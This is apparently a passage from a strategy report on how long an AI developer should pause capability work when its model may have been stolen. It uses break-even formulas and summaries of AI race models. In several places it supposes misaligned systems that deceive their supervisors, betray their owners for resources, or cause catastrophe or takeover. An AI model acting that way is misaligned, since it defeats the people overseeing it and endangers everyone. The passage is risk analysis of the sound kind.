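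All this evidence comes from officials and companies that speak in public. A secret project that stole its model may be run by different people, under more pressure and with no outside testers, so Tencent's safety document gives little reason to drop this report's assumption that the thief is careless. The change in official attitudes might still help indirectly. If the Party believes that a misaligned model could threaten its control, it has a reason to impose safeguards even on its secret projects.

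### Defence against a misaligned equal

If the rival ignores the published methods and nobody can find it, the leader can still try to protect the world from the rival's systems. The leader's aligned systems could repair software, watch for attacks and help governments prepare for engineered diseases.

The leader's greater compute is the main reason for optimism, because it lets the leader run more copies of its model on defence than the rival can run on attack. Michigan Public reported that companies using closed models to find and repair flaws may still have an advantage over attackers with open-weight models. But that advantage comes partly from having better models, and a theft gives the rival the same model. The leader can then rely only on running more copies until it builds a stronger model.

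The leader can also work openly with governments and software companies, whereas a misaligned system may have to hide its plans even from its owners. Because the leader has the same model, it can also have some copies play the attacker under close supervision and see what they find.

But having more copies does not guarantee safety, because an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw. Suppose the world's important software contains 1,000 serious flaws, and the leader puts five times as much effort into finding them as the rival. If the leader finds and repairs 99%, ten remain. If all flaws are equally hard to find and the two sides search independently, the rival will find about 60% of the 1,000, including about six of those ten. In reality the rival would probably find fewer of the ten, since both sides run the same model and its copies tend to miss the same things.

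Many defences also take longer to put in place than to invent. A model may find a flaw in a water company's control system in minutes, but the company still has to install the repair. Vaccines and better air filters have to be manufactured. An aligned system also has to obey the law and avoid casualties, while the attacker can ignore both. The roadmap does not rule out that a rogue system could cause an existential catastrophe with very little compute, for example by building up its own industry that could make new chips.

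*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a more hopeful end to such a contest in one of its two endings. An American company slows down and aligns its systems, while a Chinese developer that had stolen an earlier American model ends up with a misaligned superintelligence. The American side has more compute, and the Chinese system betrays its owners in return for a share of the resources in space. The scenario is fiction, but a much stronger side might well be able to offer such a bargain, though it would first have to know whom to bargain with.

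Plan C leaves the leader poorly prepared for defence. The roadmap puts less priority on protection against cyberattacks and engineered diseases than plans with more time do, because the company expects to hand off soon to systems far more capable than people. That is a mistake if a rival may already have the model. The leader should use some of its models during the pause to help others repair their software and prepare for outbreaks, since that work protects people even from a rival that never reads the leader's research.

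## How long to pause when theft cannot be ruled out

A leader that suspects a theft but can't confirm it should decide how long to pause capability work based on how likely the theft is, how much safer the extra months make its own system, and how dangerous it would be for the rival to win.

### The break-even probability

Suppose the leader is choosing between a short pause, after which it would finish first even if a rival has stolen the model, and a long pause, after which it would finish first only if no rival has. With a six-month lead, six months of work to the next level and a rival 70% as fast as the leader, the formula for the usable pause gives a limit of about eight and a half months without a theft and about two and a half with one. The short pause could then be two months and the long one six. Anthropic's six-week delay would fit within the short pause.

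Let q be the probability of theft. If the leader finishes first, the risk of catastrophe is m_S after the short pause and m_L after the long one. If the rival finishes first, the risk is r. The short pause then carries a risk of m_S whether or not there was a theft, and the long pause carries a risk of (1 − q)m_L + qr. The long pause is better when q is below

(m_S − m_L)/(r − m_L).

The fraction divides what the leader gains from the extra months if nobody else has the model by what the leader loses from a theft after a long pause.

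To illustrate with invented numbers, let m_S be 0.30 and m_L be 0.20. If r is 0.45, the long pause is better if the probability of theft is below 40%. If r is 0.75, that threshold falls to about 18%. Against this more reckless rival, a 10% probability of theft gives the long pause a total risk of 25.5%, compared with 30% for the short pause. At a 30% probability of theft, the long pause's total risk rises to 36.5%, so the shorter, two-month pause is better.

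The higher value of r equals Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes an effort on safety. That is a reasonable stand-in for the risk from a careless thief. The other three numbers lie between that estimate and the 7% for Plan A. But Greenblatt's estimates are for whole worlds with different amounts of political will, so the comparison shows only that the invented numbers are not outlandish.

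The limit changes a good deal with the inputs:

| Risk after the long pause, if the leader finishes first | Limit if r = 0.45 | Limit if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 (the extra months achieve little) | 12% | 4% |
| 0.20 | 40% | 18% |
| 0.10 (the extra months achieve a lot) | 57% | 31% |

A company whose models are good at alignment research can therefore tolerate a higher probability of theft. But models may speed up alignment research much less than AI research in general. According to the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, Greenblatt assumes in one estimate that the speedup in safety research equals the general speedup raised to the power 0.6. If models made AI research ten times as fast, safety research would be about four times as fast. The four extra months would then contain about 16 months of safety work at the old pace, instead of 40.

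A more reckless rival lowers the limit. If the leader reduces r from 0.75 to 0.55 by publishing methods that even a thief would use, the limit rises from 18% to 29%. At the opposite extreme, where the leader's system after a short pause is as dangerous as the rival's would be, the limit is 100%. The leader should then always take the long pause, because finishing first with such a system gains nothing.

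A company may overestimate q by counting every possible theft. Only a thief with enough chips can finish first, so a 50% chance that somebody has the weights might mean a 17% chance that a serious competitor does. A rival can also steal the model too late to win, which in this example means more than about three and a half months into the long pause.

### Pausing in steps

The leader can start with the two-month pause, which is safe in either case, and decide at the end whether to continue, rather than choosing between two months and six on the first day. The same formula applies to each further month, with q now the chance that pausing for that month will make the leader lose the race. If another month of work would lower the risk from 26% to 24%, the leader should continue as long as that chance is below about 4% against the more reckless rival, or about 10% against the other.

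Waiting gives the leader a chance to detect a theft. It could find traces of an intruder in its records, or a friendly government could notice a foreign project buying chips or making unexpectedly fast progress. If nothing turns up, the leader can lower its estimate of q, but how far depends on how likely it was to notice a real theft. The table starts from a 25% probability of theft and assumes that the leader never raises a false alarm.

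| Chance of noticing a real theft each month | Probability of theft after 2 quiet months | After 4 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 21% | 20% |
| 20% | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 8% | 2% | 0.5% |

If the leader has a 20% chance of noticing a theft, two months without any sign of one bring the probability of theft just below the 18% limit, and the leader can extend the pause. With a 5% chance, even six such months are not enough. A company that is bad at detecting theft therefore learns very little by waiting, and should decide how long to pause much as it would have on the first day.

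The leader probably has little chance of noticing a theft early on, when it most needs to, because a thief that keeps its new models private reveals little until it releases something. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an economic model of AI firms that agree to slow down together, includes this delay between building a capability and revealing it. A longer delay makes breaking the agreement more attractive, because a firm can build a larger lead before the others respond. A rival with a stolen model has the same incentive. If six months usually pass between a breakthrough and its release, the rival's public models give the leader no useful information during a four-month pause.

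The leader can also rule out careless thieves after fewer quiet months than skilled ones. Suppose the 25% consists of a 15% chance that criminals took the model and a 10% chance that an intelligence service did. Each month, the leader would have a 50% chance of noticing the criminals but only a 5% chance of noticing the intelligence service. After two quiet months, the total has fallen to about 15%, but the chance that an intelligence service has the model is still about 10%. If only the intelligence service has enough chips to finish first, the leader has no more reason to extend the pause than it had at the start.

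A sign of theft is useful even if it comes late. In the example, if the leader discovers the theft after three months and resumes at once, it finishes about two weeks behind the thief, a gap it might close by moving chips from its products to research. If it discovers the theft after five months, it finishes almost two and a half months behind.

The leader might also see no sign of a rival because a thief has tested its copy, found that the model deceives its supervisors, and held back. *Negative Results in Science*, by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, studies a similar situation, in which two players each receive private information about the same risky project and compete to invest in it first. A player who sees that the other has not invested can't tell whether the other has learned nothing yet or has learned something bad. Both therefore want more evidence before they invest, and they move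 later than they would if all the information were public. If a thief has held back because it found deception, the leader's own model is dangerous too, which is a reason to pause for longer. A thief as careless as the one in this scenario seems unlikely to hold back, but a more careful one might.

Two careful developers may also fail to stop if neither can see what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research brings a growing risk of disaster for both. Once the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if the other stops too. But each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay, and each thinks the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops.

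When trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes, even if both are in fact rational. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race to the end, depending on what each expects of the other. At high levels, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A moderate improvement in detection speed can make early stopping less likely, because a firm that will quickly learn of the other's stop is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. A large enough improvement makes early stopping more likely again.

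A hidden thief resembles the firm that never stops in Fudenberg and Koh's model, except that the leader doesn't know whether it has an opponent. Stopping is much less risky for a leader that pauses in steps, because it can resume, whereas a firm that stops in the model can never start again. The model also assumes that only the more advanced firm's research creates danger, so a stolen copy would add no risk until the thief moved ahead. That is too optimistic if the thief runs the copy without safeguards.

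### When information makes a race more dangerous

So far, better information about the rival has helped the leader choose, but it can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this in a simple model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

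A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it. The other teams get 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

Armstrong and colleagues compare how likely disaster is when teams know more or less about their own and each other's capability. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give a probability of disaster of zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both.

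When every team's capability is public, the leading team knows exactly how much safety it can choose and still win. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1, so with no lead it takes no precautions. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety sharply if that capability is low, but a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too, which happens less often than a close race. Public information is therefore usually more dangerous than private information, but it can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking.

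Theft fits part of this model of the race well. A stolen copy closes the gap between the two best AI models, so both sides would abandon their precautions if they knew of the theft and had the same number of chips. But a thief with a tenth of the chips would still be well behind, because capability in the race has to include everything that helps a team finish first.

Other assumptions also fit theft badly. One is that the teams' capabilities are independent, but a stolen copy is exactly as capable as the original. Another is that all teams have the same kind of information in each of the three situations. A thief knows how capable the leader's model is, while the leader doesn't know that the thief has it. A third is that teams choose their safety level only once, which rules out pausing in steps.

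*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the highest score always wins, because research involves luck. It adds a number called decisiveness, which measures how reliably a better performance leads to victory. When decisiveness is zero, each side has an even chance whatever it does. As decisiveness grows, the outcome approaches that of the earlier model.

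Knowing that the race is close is then much less dangerous. If two states know they are exactly level, the equations give a safety level of 2 divided by the product of decisiveness and enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, both states take every precaution if decisiveness is 2 or less, half of them at 4, and a tenth at 20. With enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information, averaged over all possible gaps, until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

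Whether a leader should want to know about a theft therefore depends partly on how predictable the rest of the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one and when people expect fast progress. Both could be true of the step after Min-H, especially if that step mainly needs more compute. If it needs a new idea that either side might find first, decisiveness is lower, and the leader has less to gain by dropping its precautions.

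In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly to catch up. When it learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A leader that wrongly believes a rival has its model could similarly think it is in a close race and cut its alignment work short.

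Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's carelessness contributes more to the risk. Each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit, so it is tempted to cut them. A weaker competitor also has a reason to take more care, because its choices now matter even if it loses, but the temptation to cut precautions is stronger. This correction is important for a stolen model because a badly controlled copy could do great harm even if its owner never takes the lead.

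It also changes the break-even probability. Suppose that after a theft, the short pause carries a 40% risk instead of 30%, because the thief may cause a catastrophe before the leader finishes. The break-even probability against the more reckless rival then rises from 18% to 22%. This weakens the case for shortening the pause because of possible theft, but doesn't eliminate it.

In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI companies published capabilities results while continuing to invest in safety, contrary to what the earlier model predicts. They also warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

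### Improving the work while someone may be about to publish

The closest match to a pause of uncertain length comes from the economics of science. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) studies researchers who make breakthroughs in private and then decide how long to develop them before publishing. More time improves the work, but whoever publishes first gets the credit. A researcher doesn't know whether a competitor has had the same breakthrough, and may publish early for fear of being beaten.

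If the second to publish gets nothing, a researcher should keep working as long as the paper's monthly percentage gain in value exceeds the chance that a competitor will publish that month. If another month would make the paper 10% better and the chance is 6%, the researcher should wait. If the chance is 15%, the researcher should publish. Fear of a competitor is enough to shorten the wait, even if no competitor exists.

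Bobtcheff and colleagues show that two evenly matched researchers have only one stable pattern of behaviour, which depends on how often breakthroughs come and how quickly further work improves them. Getting better at finding ideas affects the quality of the researchers' published work differently from getting better at developing them. Similarly, if AI speeds up alignment research, each extra month of a pause is worth more, but if it also speeds up rivals, the leader is more likely to lose the race during each extra month.

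The private breakthrough resembles a hidden theft more closely than anything in the two models of technology races, because the leader has to keep improving its work without knowing whether anyone else can finish it. But a thief can get the model only because the leader has built it, whereas competing scientists can make the same discovery independently. Much of the danger therefore depends on the leader's security, which the leader can improve before the pause begins.

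The stakes also differ, because a scientist who publishes a mediocre paper first still gets the credit, while a developer that finishes first with a misaligned system may lose as much as everyone else. A company that treats its alignment work like a race to publish will therefore stop too early. The break-even formula avoids this mistake because it includes the risk from the leader's own system.

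### A leader that does not know, and one that suspects

A leader unaware of a theft will probably behave more safely than one that suspects it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development in a competitive game. They chose the unsafe option less often when they were ahead, and more often when they fell behind or after their opponent had chosen it. The race itself influenced them more than their general attitude to risk did. The participants were playing a simplified game and were not company boards, but the result agrees with the models. *AI 2027* offers a similar guess about governments, in a scenario where China's theft of an American model called Agent-2 intensifies the race between the two countries.

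The leader's good behaviour protects the world only if the leader finishes first. In the running example, a leader that doesn't know its model was stolen takes the long pause and the rival finishes first, which puts the risk at 45% or 75%. If the leader had suspected the theft and taken the short pause, the risk would have been 30%. But if there was no theft, taking the short pause gives up four months of useful work and needlessly raises the risk from 20% to 30%.

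Not knowing about a theft can still be safer if the leader would panic. Suppose a leader that learned of the theft would drop its pause entirely, and its own system would then carry a 50% risk. Finding out would still make the world safer if the rival's system carried a 75% risk, but slightly less safe if it carried a 45% risk.

The case for ignorance is stronger in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose the leader wrongly believes it is far enough ahead to choose a safety level of 0.8. A thief that is secretly level with the leader and knows its choice can win by being only slightly less careful, with a safety level of 0.79. The probability of disaster is then about 21%. If both knew they were level, neither would take precautions and disaster would be certain.

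That conclusion depends on a thief that calculates precisely and believes the danger is real. The rival in this scenario runs the model without much care even when it has time to be careful, so the leader gains little by staying calm. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of states that can deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe, gives another reason to expect trouble, even from moderately hostile rivals. Such a state does not use the technology while it is behind but may use it once it has caught up. A theft lets it catch up in a day, whether or not the leader notices.

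If everyone expects theft, on the other hand, racing might become less attractive. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that a winner whose weights are easy to steal will not stay ahead for long, so winning is worth less and losing is less frightening. The post does not claim that this effect is likely or that better security is harmful overall. The effect also would not reassure a leader that learned of an unexpected theft halfway through a pause.

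An intelligence agency that discovered such a theft would have to decide whether to tell the company. It could tell the company with less worry if they had agreed beforehand how the company would respond. For example, the company could commit to pausing for two months in every case, and to extending the pause only while the estimated probability of theft stayed below a preset limit. If the company then learned of a theft, it would shorten the pause to two months, or end it at once if two months had already passed, but it would not skip the pause.
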